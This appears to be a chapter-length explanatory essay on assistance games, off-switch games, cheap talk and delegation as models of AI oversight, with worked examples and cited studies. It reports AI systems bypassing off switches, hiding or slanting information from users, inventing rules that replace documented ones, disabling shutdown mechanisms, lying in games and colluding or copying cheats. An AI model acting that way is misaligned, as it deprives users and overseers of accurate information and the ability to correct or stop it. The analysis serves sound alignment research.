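Clarifying questions help when the principal has wishes it has not expressed, and the structure of an assistance game gives the agent a reason to ask them. The agent learns most from questions whose answers it cannot predict. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.47 bits on average when the agent is already 90% sure of the answer. Many benchmarks for clarifying questions assume that the user knows every requirement and will state it when asked, so a good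 score on them does not show that an agent could help the shop owner.

When the principal lacks the knowledge, the agent can look for it in the surroundings, as the more successful TiGanEval agents did in the project's records. If the knowledge isn't there either, the agent can only show the principal a result early, while it is still easy to change. For the payment module, that would mean trying it on a few test orders before any customer uses it.

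Developers can also reduce how much people need to convey. Nayebi's bound grows with the number of objectives, so it helps to agree on a small set for each use. People need to tell a coding assistant what working, well-documented software looks like, but not their views on most moral questions. If AI systems only have to agree with people, and not with one another, the communication required grows in proportion to the number of parties, N, instead of N².

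An agent given a short list of aims can sacrifice everything the list omits, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on proxies shows. Narrow aims are therefore safest for an agent with narrow powers. A coding assistant that knows nothing about its user's finances should not have access to the user's bank account.

### When the agent infers the wrong wish

An agent that acts on unstated wishes will sometimes infer wishes its principal doesn't have. While repairing a shop's payment module, for example, it might conclude that the owner also wants all past double charges refunded, and send out refunds she meant to check first.

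Suppose an agent believes with probability p that the user wants an extra step. The step gains 1 if she wants it and loses 9 if she doesn't. Taking it without asking has an expected value of p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.9. At 0.8, acting on the guess loses 1 on average, and following the literal instruction gains nothing. Asking first gains 0.8 minus the inconvenience of the question, so the agent should normally ask. If an unwanted step would lose only 0.1, acting at once gains 0.78 on average, and asking is better only if the inconvenience is less than 0.02.

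This calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of p, and an overconfident agent will skip the questions it most needs to ask. Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed TiGanEval runs across all the models they tested, including some small ones. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it had made up, and kept defending it across submissions. In another ten, it acted on the user's mistaken belief even though the project's records contradicted it. Training agents to rely more on their own inferences might make them less likely to act on a user's mistaken belief but more likely to replace documented rules with their own.

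The benchmark may also understate the risk, because it scores only the five requirements. An agent that meets all five loses no points for making an unwanted addition.

Before doing anything hard to undo, an agent can reduce the danger by listing the requirements it has inferred, so that the user can strike out the wrong ones. This works when the user can recognise which ones are wrong. The shop owner could not judge a warning about double charges from a list alone, so the agent would also have to show her the payment records.

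## Shared goals without shared information

An AI system that has exactly the same goals as its user may still bypass her off switch, keep quiet about a danger or hide things from her. Any of these can be the best way to serve her when the two know different things and cannot easily share what they know. Such behaviour may look to an observer just like that of a system with goals of its own.

### The off-switch game

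*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the simplest case. A human can switch an AI off, but the AI moves first. It can act at once and bypass the switch, propose the action and wait for her to approve it or switch the AI off, or switch itself off. Because this is an assistance game, both sides receive whatever the action is worth to the human, or 0 if it doesn't go ahead.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 2 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. If the AI waits for her approval, and she knows what she wants, she will approve the action only if it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks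 the action could be either good or bad for her.

The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. In the same example, if she gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 1.4 − 2.3e, so the AI should wait only if she errs less than 39% of the time. An AI that was 95% sure of a good outcome should wait only if she errs less than about 7% of the time, and a completely certain AI should wait only for someone who never errs. Not waiting is sometimes sensible, since a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident AI would treat competent adults the same way. Making the AI as unsure as possible wouldn't solve this, because the AI would then be of little use.

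The game also makes the human's decision the AI's only source of information about her wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide whether to act.

### When the human knows less

The argument for waiting also assumes that the human knows what the action will do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The state of the world is random, and the human and the AI each observe part of it. The AI has the same three options as before, and if it waits, the human approves the action or switches the AI off. The human is still perfectly rational, the two still share one payoff, and getting her approval does not reduce it.

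In their File Deletion Game, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it earns 0.

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
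|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | 5 |

Suppose first that the AI always waits. On version 1.0, the user faces an even chance of 3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or 5, which averages 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

If the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, and the user still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, the expected payoff rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of strategies does as well.

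The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0. The user would have refused to run it because she couldn't tell it from code that would crash her computer. On version 2.0, she would have approved the legacy code anyway. An observer would see only that the AI runs code without her permission and that the code fails half the time.

Giving the user the missing fact would change this, but correcting the AI's goals would not, because they are already right. If the AI can tell her which kind of code it has, she approves only the two good combinations, and always waiting earns an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

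### Who should make the decision

Garber and colleagues prove that the better-informed side can always make the decision without lowering the payoff, even if it doesn't know everything. If the human knows everything relevant that the AI has observed, the AI can always wait for the human to decide. If the AI knows everything relevant that the human has observed, it never needs to wait.

The same holds if one side can report all its observations to the other. In the File Deletion Game, the user could tell the AI her version and let it decide, which would also give a payoff of 2. The payoff is the same whichever side reports, but the user stays in control only if the AI reports to her. Developers who care about control should therefore take particular care over what the system tells people, as well as what people tell the system.

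### How more information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that an AI can defer less as the human learns more. Their example is a variant of the game with three equally likely versions and two equally likely kinds of code.

| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first, the user sees only the first digit of her version number. She refuses if it is 1, because running the code is then a bad bet whichever kind the AI has, and approves if it is 2. The AI's best choice is always to wait, which gives an expected payoff of 6/6 = 1.

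Then she learns the full version number. The best plan is now for her to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on 1.1 and 2.0. Those answers are right for code B, but they are wrong for code A on versions 1.0 and 1.1. So the AI waits for her answer when it has code B and runs code A without asking. The expected payoff rises to 8/6, or 4/3, but the AI now defers in only half of cases.

The example shows that informing people is not a reliable way to make an AI defer, but it is no argument for keeping them uninformed. Even if the AI still waited every time, the fully informed user would earn 7/6, more than before. If the AI also told her which kind of code it had, waiting every time would earn 5/3, the most possible in this game.

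Taking information away from the AI can also backfire. In another example, an assistant offers to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If it can tell whether the code has few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only when there are many. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases.

A limited channel between the human and the AI can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues prove that allowing one more message can change an AI from always waiting to mostly acting alone. It can use its few messages for the cases where the human's knowledge matters most and handle the rest without asking. Once it has enough messages to report everything it has observed, it can go back to always waiting at no loss.

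Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. Some of these effects do not require sophisticated reasoning by the human, since they persist when she infers nothing from the AI's waiting. Giving such a person more information can even lower the shared payoff, in which case the AI may have a reason to withhold it.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide things

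An AI interferes with observations when it takes an action that leaves the human less informed than another action with the same effect on the world would have. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why an AI with the human's own goals might do this.

One reason for an AI to hide information from a user is to pass on something it knows. For example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The AI knows which versions will work with her other software but cannot tell her. Its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. She can then pick any version she sees, without knowing that the list has been shortened.

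Whether this counts as hiding information depends on what she knows about the AI's behavior. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn which ones work from the short list but not from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human knows the AI's whole strategy, an optimal AI never has to leave her less informed. A real user may not know the strategy and could wrongly conclude that the missing versions no longer exist.

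An AI may also alter what a person sees to find out what she prefers. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers for a job, both with ordinary processors. The AI will later have to choose for her between an ordinary computer and one with graphics chips, and it doesn't know which she would want. If it makes one of today's computers look as if it has graphics chips, it will learn her preference from her choice. This is harder to defend than the shortened list, because the AI shows her something false.

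The third reason is human error. A user has to choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues use a common model in which people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the manual, the user will often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4, the average, and rarely chooses wrongly. For one level of human error, her expected payoff is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

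Better communication removes the first two reasons but not necessarily the third. If the AI can tell the user everything it knows, it no longer has to shorten the list. It would still have a reason to disguise the computers, because it doesn't know her preferences, but that reason disappears if she can also state them. Neither kind of communication helps with the manual, since neither side has any private information to send.

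Emmons and colleagues used a simulation to measure how many options an AI should hide from a human choosing one of five products. Each product had one quality that she could see and another that only the AI might see. When the AI had no private information, each extra product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more private information it had, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point, because hiding a product also discarded what she knew about it. When her choices were almost random, the AI did best by hiding four products, effectively choosing for her.

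### When asking has a price

These models mostly attach no penalty to messages, although answering a question takes someone's time. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) added a penalty for each message to the off-switch game. An AI that is certain of the human's preferences then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because it could learn nothing from her answer. An uncertain AI defers only if her decision is worth more than the penalty, which must therefore be below 0.9 in the first example above.

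Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role should not penalise messages to the AI. This is good advice for training, because a grader that marks down every question will teach a model to stop asking. But answering questions still takes people's time, so developers also have to make questions quick to answer.

The drawbacks of asking a question do more damage when people don't know how to interpret it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item off a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The human operator cannot see this, and she can stop the robot only if it asks her first.

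The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. She values the retrieval at 430 if the shelf is sound and at −840 if it isn't, so its expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would tell the robot to go ahead if it asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot says nothing and the stack falls.

If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she takes the question as a warning and stops the robot. Tong calculates that this understanding would raise the expected payoff by 96, even allowing for the robot's doubt about whether she would want to stop it. In the model, the robot can only ask or not ask. A real robot could tell the operator that the bracket is broken, which would work as well, provided she believes it.

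### Fuller reports and better questions

Since partial disclosure can make an AI defer less, developers should aim for reports that cover everything relevant to a decision. In the File Deletion Game, such a report can be a single word, "legacy" or "modern". But a report on a large software project may leave out something important because nobody, including the AI, realised it mattered. Emmons and colleagues also point out that people and AI systems may fail to understand each other even when they can exchange text freely.

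Questions also have to be a reliable sign that something needs the user's attention. If an assistant asks for approval before every trivial step, its user can't tell which request is the warning about the bracket. When an assistant filters what people see, it should say so and let them see the rest. The CUDA list could end with a note that the assistant has hidden four incompatible versions, with an option to show them.

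### Deference as a rule

Developers could also require the AI to wait for approval even when acting alone would earn more reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an AI with five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task itself. The goals' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify bypassing the human. The AI therefore waits regardless of what it and the human each know, which avoids the surprising results in Garber and colleagues' examples.

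Such a rule can lose value. In the File Deletion Game, an AI that always waits and cannot report the type of code earns 1 instead of 7/4. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study the stronger rule of following every order. They prove that a robot that correctly models a fallible human and acts on its best estimate of her preferences does better than one that always obeys, because the obedient robot repeats her mistakes. A self-driving car, for example, should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

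Nayebi also proves that deference alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a careless human can approve something harmful. In his design, the human's average payoff is at least 0 if she switches the AI off whenever her information suggests she should, and if shutting down is safe on average. The second condition could fail if the AI is landing an aircraft.

The case for the rule is that the AI's own judgment may be wrong. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys less than it should, and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. They therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience for now, though in the long run they would like robots to decide for themselves. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an AI that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring if it is overconfident or starts from wrong assumptions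 about people. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff in a model may not capture everything people want, so a strategy that maximises it can still be undesirable.

The File Deletion Game shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose the AI mistakes one kind of code for the other with probability r. If it runs whatever it believes to be legacy code without asking, the expected payoff is 7/4 − 2r, which is better than always waiting unless r is above 37.5%. But if the penalty for a crash is 100 instead of 5, always waiting is better once r is above about 3%. The rule is therefore most valuable where mistakes would be severe, and it also protects people if the AI turns out to have different goals.

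A model may also break the rule. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which older models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models tested resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message.

Where the rule holds, a user can recover some of the lost payoff by giving permission in advance. If she tells the AI that it may run legacy code without asking, the two of them earn the full 7/4 and the AI has not bypassed her.

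## Advice from an agent whose goals differ

Fuller reports solve most of the problems an AI system and its user face when they share a goal. When their goals differ, the AI may gain by slanting its reports, so the user also has to judge whether they are true. The gap between their goals then limits how much information the AI's advice can convey, even if communication is otherwise perfect.

### Why exact advice breaks down

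Suppose the watering machine becomes an adviser, which can send the gardener any message but leaves the watering to her. It still measures w, the day's right amount of water, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 litre. Her loss is still the squared error. But the adviser's maker also sells water, and the adviser aims for her to use w + b, where the bias b is 0.12 litres. The gardener knows about the bias but cannot check the reading. Economists call such free, uncheckable messages cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model of which this is the standard example.

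If the gardener took every report literally, the adviser would report w + 0.12. If she learned to subtract 0.12, it would add 0.24 instead. No code can keep revealing w exactly, because the adviser can always gain by choosing the message that stands for a slightly higher amount. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so full honesty is not an equilibrium.

The adviser can still report truthfully if the code is vaguer. Suppose it reports only "low" when w is below 0.26 and "high" when it is above. The gardener responds with the middle of the interval, which is 0.13 litres for "low" and 0.63 for "high". When w is 0.2, the adviser wants her to give 0.32 litres. "Low" leads to 0.19 litres too little and "high" to 0.31 too much, so the adviser truthfully reports "low". It would like to exaggerate a little, but the code allows only a large exaggeration. When w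 is exactly 0.26, the adviser wants 0.38 litres, which is 0.25 away from both amounts, so it is indifferent between the two reports.

A boundary at 0.5 would not work. The gardener would give 0.25 or 0.75 litres, and an adviser that measured 0.45 would want 0.57 and report "high".

The same reasoning fixes the length of every interval. Let t be the boundary between an interval of length ℓ and the next one up, of length ℓ′. The gardener gives t − ℓ/2 for the lower message and t + ℓ′/2 for the upper one. At the boundary the adviser must be indifferent, so the amount it wants, t + b, has to lie halfway between the two:

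t + b = t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4

It follows that ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. In the example, the intervals are 0.26 and 0.74 litres long, a difference of 0.48, which is 4 × 0.12. Three intervals would not fit, because even if the first had almost no length, the other two would be about 0.48 and 0.96 litres long, and the whole range is only 1 litre. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two intervals don't fit and the advice is worthless.

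*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in the original proof that interval equilibria exist in general, and supplies a correct proof.

With a bias of 0.12, the gardener's average loss is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, without advice. With a shared goal, two words would leave a loss of 0.021 and more words would reduce it further, but more words do not help her when the adviser is biased. For small biases the loss is roughly a third of the bias, so a bias of 0.01 leads to a loss of about 0.0033, as much as the dial with five settings caused when the machine's goal was right.

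Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) prove in *Noisy talk* that, for this same example, adding a small enough amount of random error to the messages can make both sides better off at almost every level of bias.

The mistrust also hurts the adviser. The adviser's average loss is the gardener's plus b², or about 0.050 with two intervals. If it could convey w exactly, its loss would be 0.0144. Under further assumptions that this example meets, Crawford and Sobel show that both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they could choose before the adviser learned w. They may still end up in a worse one, because it is always an equilibrium for the adviser to send meaningless messages and the gardener to ignore them.

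### Language models as advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as the adviser, in 39,569 calls. Each prompt gave the model the true value of w, a bias and the payoff rules, and asked for one short message to the receiver. Some prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff and others stressed honesty, but the instruction made almost no difference.

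The table compares the messages with the most informative equilibrium. A score of 1 means the message reveals which twentieth of the range contains w, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The models' scores exclude Llama-3.3-70B because it broke the format rules too often.

| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
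| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows, mostly by stating the true value, w, plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of w + 0.01. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover w. At a bias of 0.12, even a gardener who believed the inflated number would lose only 0.0144, less than half of what she loses in equilibrium.

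People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts, so this tendency is not unique to AI. The models also didn't simply lack the ability to be vague. When the prompt mentioned how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. The reasoning models may have worked out the intervals or remembered a textbook formula.

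The benchmark gave the models no reason to be vague. Its receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, so it learned to remove a constant exaggeration. With such a receiver, an adviser that reveals w has a loss of b², and one that uses the equilibrium intervals has a larger loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

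The models also got their bias from a number in the prompt, not from training. A model that had learned to favour its maker's products might not disclose this bias, or might be unable to describe it accurately, so its user would not know how much to correct for. The benchmark shows that these models do not automatically respond to a stated conflict of interest with strategic vagueness, but it is weak evidence about advisers with hidden biases.

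Models are less forthcoming in some other games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), researchers told each model that it had publicly announced an action and should maximise its own outcome, then asked what it would actually do. Lying rates averaged 56.6% across nine models and ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) examined 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection. The models deceived one another mainly by evasion and seldom lied outright. They became more evasive under social pressure, though this rarely helped them win.

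In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a bias built into training by giving the adviser's role to a simple reinforcement learner, which earned a higher reward the closer the receiver's action came to w + b. The learner was a table of estimated payoffs for each pairing of a state with a message, not a language model. They prove that, unless the bias is very small, such a learner never settles into any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it grouped the highest states under shared messages. For lower states, its messages identified the state almost exactly, but the code kept changing as each state took over the message of a state above it.

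Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium, but this receiver always interpreted the current code correctly. Calvano and colleagues expect advice to be less informative if the receiver learns more slowly than the adviser, as might happen when a person's assistant is updated often.

### Advisers that commit to a rule

In cheap talk models, the adviser chooses its message after seeing the facts. In Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the adviser commits to a rule for what it will reveal in each case before seeing the facts, and the receiver knows the rule.

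Researchers disagree about whether to model an AI's advice as cheap talk or as following a rule the AI has committed to. Hasani Balyani and colleagues prefer cheap talk because a model answers after seeing its input and cannot bind itself to a rule that outsiders can verify. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) treats a deployed model as committed because its weights are fixed. Fixed weights keep a model's rule stable, but a user learns the rule only through experience or testing. Assuming commitment is most reasonable for a widely used model that rarely changes, and least reasonable for one with a long memory or frequent updates.

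If the adviser could bind itself in advance, it would choose complete honesty, which would solve the gardener's problem. Its average loss is always hers plus 0.0144, provided she responds as well as she can to what it reveals, so minimizing her loss also minimizes its own.

An adviser that always wants the same action is more troublesome. Suppose 30% of a shop's products suit a customer. Without advice she buys nothing, which is the right decision for 70% of the products. The shop's AI assistant wants her to buy every product. It commits to recommending all the suitable products and three in seven of the unsuitable ones, which together make up 60% of the stock. Half of the recommended products suit her, so she is just willing to buy them. She still makes the right decision for 70% of the products, because she buys the 30% that suit her and leaves the 40% that the assistant doesn't recommend.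 The assistant has raised her purchases from none of the products to 60% of them without making her any better off.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this to n yes-or-no questions. The user scores a point for each right answer, and the AI scores one each time she answers "yes". If the questions are independent, she again does no better than her own best guesses. If they are related, she may gain, because a message that makes one "yes" plausible can reveal the answer to another.

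Let R₀ be the number of questions she would get right on average without advice. If the AI uses the best rule for itself, Yachbes and Tardos prove that her average score with advice is at most

(n + R₀)/2

The advice can therefore remove at most half of her errors. Guessing alone gets at least half the answers right, so the advice can raise her score by at most 50%.

The proof relies on a trick any such AI can use. The AI draws a decoy set of answers from the same distribution as the real one and shows the user both, without revealing which is real. Any "yes" in either set then has at least an even chance of being right, so she is willing to follow it. The trick guarantees the AI a certain number of "yes" answers, and its best rule must do at least as well, which limits how much can be left for the user.

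In one example with six related questions, advice raises the user's score from 3.1 to 3.9, about 26%. The true maximum gain is therefore between 26% and 50%, but a user may gain less, or nothing. These figures also apply only if she knows the AI's rule. A customer who wrongly believed that the shop's assistant was honest could do much worse than with no advice. If it recommended everything, she would be right only 30% of the time.

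### Smaller biases and checkable evidence

The most direct fix is to reduce the bias with the remedies for misspecified or misgeneralised values. Cutting it from 0.12 to 0.04 litres raises the number of intervals from two to four and lowers the gardener's loss from 0.035 to 0.013. But she has to know that the bias has shrunk, or she will keep interpreting the messages as she did before. Most of the remaining loss arises because mistrust makes the messages vague. If an adviser with a bias of 0.04 did the watering itself, the loss would be only 0.0016, which is an argument for sometimes handing over the decision instead of asking for advice.

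When the gardener can check the adviser's evidence, the advice can become exact without any change in the adviser's goal. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which the better-informed side can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose the adviser can either show a tamper-proof reading of w, the litres the plant needs, or show nothing, and the gardener gives 0.5 litres when she sees nothing. The adviser wants her to give 0.12 litres more than w, so it gains from silence only when w is between 0.26 and 0.5. The plant therefore needs less than 0.5 litres on silent days, so she should give less. The same argument applies to any lower amount above 0, so she should take silence to mean that w is 0. The adviser therefore shows every reading.

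This works only if the gardener knows that the adviser has a reading. If the sensor sometimes fails, the adviser can withhold a reading, and she might think the sensor failed. She must also be able to understand the evidence. A coding assistant can show that a program passed its tests, but a user who cannot judge the tests learns little from this. The assistant may also have chosen which tests to run. Developers can limit this by fixing the tests in advance and recording every run.

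### Trusting advice only within limits

A user may not know whether an adviser is biased, or in which direction. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume that the adviser reports its belief truthfully with a known probability α. Otherwise it may send any message, and the user prepares for the worst case, in which the adviser tries to harm her as much as possible.

They prove that her best policy always has the same form. She accepts reports inside a "trust region" at face value and combines them with her own knowledge. She treats a report outside the region as if it were the closest report on the boundary, where closeness depends on what is at stake in her decision.

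Their illustration is an AI system that estimates the probability that a scan shows cancer. To put numbers on it, suppose that its honest estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, and that the doctor's loss is the squared error of her final estimate. Dworczak and Smolin's equations then give these trust regions:

| Probability that the adviser is truthful | Estimates the doctor accepts as reported |
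|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 80% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the doctor thinks there is a 90% chance that the adviser is aligned, she treats a report of 99% as 76%. In the worst case, a misaligned adviser sends very high reports whenever the true estimate is below 50%. About 19% of the reports above 76% then come from a misaligned adviser, about patients whose probability of cancer averages 25%. The rest are truthful and average 88%. The average probability of cancer across both groups is 76%, so that is the right estimate for any report above 76%.

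The method loses information when the adviser is truthful, because the doctor discounts the reports that would have been most informative. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that near-certain conclusions should require other evidence, such as a follow-up test, which would recover some of that information.

A user who has only two possible actions and no information of her own generally gains nothing from partial trust, so she should follow the adviser always or never. Suppose half of all proposed code changes gain 6 if she approves them and the other half lose 2. Approving everything gains 2 on average, following a truthful adviser gains 3, and following one that is always wrong loses 1. If α is the probability that the adviser is truthful rather than always wrong, following it gains 3α − (1 − α) on average, which is more than 2 only when α is above 75%.

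Advice can be useful at much lower levels of trust when there are more possible states of the world and more actions. If the adviser's information is rich enough, the level of trust α may only need to exceed one divided by the number of states, because a misaligned adviser cannot cancel out all the truthful messages.

The weak point is that nobody can currently measure α, the probability that an advanced AI system is truthful, and the table shows how much depends on it. The user also has to know how often a truthful adviser would give each report. A trust region doesn't prevent small biases in the middle of the range, where an adviser could add five percentage points to every estimate without leaving the region.

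### Consulting several advisers

The gardener could also ask a second adviser with the opposite bias, perhaps from a utility that wants to save water. One aims for w + 0.12 and the other for w − 0.12. If she gives d litres more than the plant needs, their average loss is

½(d − 0.12)² + ½(d + 0.12)² = d² + 0.0144

This is her own loss plus a constant, so the biases cancel exactly.

Collina and colleagues show why this helps when advisers commit to rules and the user knows them. Suppose the two advisers' rules leave the gardener with an average loss of 0.01. If either adviser switched to reporting w exactly, she would water perfectly, and the advisers' average loss would fall by 0.01. At least one of them would gain by switching, so these rules cannot be an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to any loss above zero, so she learns what she needs in every equilibrium.

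The general theorem assumes that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's payoff in every case. If a perfectly aligned adviser could tell her the best action, then in any equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that adviser. She doesn't need to know the weights. A similar guarantee holds under weaker conditions if she tests all the advisers first and then uses only the best one, because each can win her over by offering better advice.

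In Collina and colleagues' main example, a doctor has AI advisers that each favour one drug company's products. If every relevant company has an adviser, the commercial biases cancel out, even though no single adviser is trustworthy.

Researchers also tested whether a mix of flawed advisers can match a person's values better than any one of them. They made 100 AI judges by rewording a single prompt and had them rate films. The best weighted mix matched real people's average ratings with 71% to 75% less squared error than the best single judge. A plain average did worse than the best single judge, so a user cannot just average the answers she gets. In small simulated markets, adding a second adviser often provided a large part of the benefit.

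The theorem assumes that the advisers reach an equilibrium, which may be very hard to compute, and that the user draws the right conclusions from everything they tell her. Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized" for these reasons.

A more practical danger is that the advisers share a bias. If both of the gardener's advisers wanted her to use more water, no weighting of their goals would remove that bias, and adding a third adviser who shared it would not help. Companies train their models on similar text and often with similar kinds of grader, so the models are likely to share faults, such as a tendency to cheat on tests. An adviser from a different company adds protection only if its faults are different.

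Advisers might also collude. In an equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing its rule alone, but several might gain by changing their rules together. Two water sellers could pay a third adviser to repeat their inflated figures, and a gardener who took the agreement as proof would overwater. Gentzkow and Kamenica, whom Yachbes and Tardos cite, identify conditions under which competing advisers reveal at least as much as colluding ones would, but those conditions need not hold for AI systems.

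AI advisers may collude without an explicit agreement, since most of the agents in Vaid's experiments copied a cheat after seeing a teammate use it. In Collina and colleagues' main model, the user talks to each adviser privately. Keeping real advisers from reading one another's answers would make copying harder, but it would not remove a bias they had all acquired in training.

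## How much to delegate to an imperfectly aligned agent

A gardener who cannot trust her watering machine's advice can still do better by letting it water the garden than by asking for its advice, even though delegating does not correct the machine's goal. Limiting what the machine may do can improve the result further, also without changing its goal.

### Capping what the agent may do

As before, the machine measures w, the right amount of water, and aims for w + b, with b = 0.12. The gardener's average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833, if she gives 0.5 litres every day, and 0.0352 if she uses the machine's advice. If she hands over the watering, the machine gives 0.12 litres too much every day, and the loss is 0.12² = 0.0144.

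The economist Bengt Holmström asked in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984) which actions a principal should permit when she cannot pay the agent to behave differently. Anesi and Seidmann explain in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (2009) that the answer for this example is a cap, which lets the agent do as it likes up to some limit.

Let the cap be c. On days when w is below c − b, the machine gives w + b and the loss is b². On all other days it gives c and the loss is (c − w)². The average loss is therefore

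b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3

As the cap c rises, the average loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The best cap here is therefore 0.88 litres. It takes effect on days when w is above 0.76, and the average need on those days is also 0.88 litres. With this cap, the average loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0121.

The table gives the gardener's average loss for several biases.

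| Bias | No advice | Cheap talk | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0833 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.12 | 0.0833 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.20 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

Full delegation beats deciding uninformed as long as the bias b is below about 0.289 (b² < 1/12). With a cap, delegation is better for any bias below 0.5. At a bias of 0.5, the cap is 0.5 litres and the machine gives that amount every day, so delegating is no better than the gardener choosing the amount herself. Anesi and Seidmann cite proofs that no other arrangement without payments would do better than the best cap in this example.

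The gardener has to keep to the arrangement. When the machine gives 0.5 litres, she can work out that the plant needed only 0.38, and she will want to take some water back. If the machine predicted that she would do so, it would give more to compensate, and its choices would become as unreliable as its advice.

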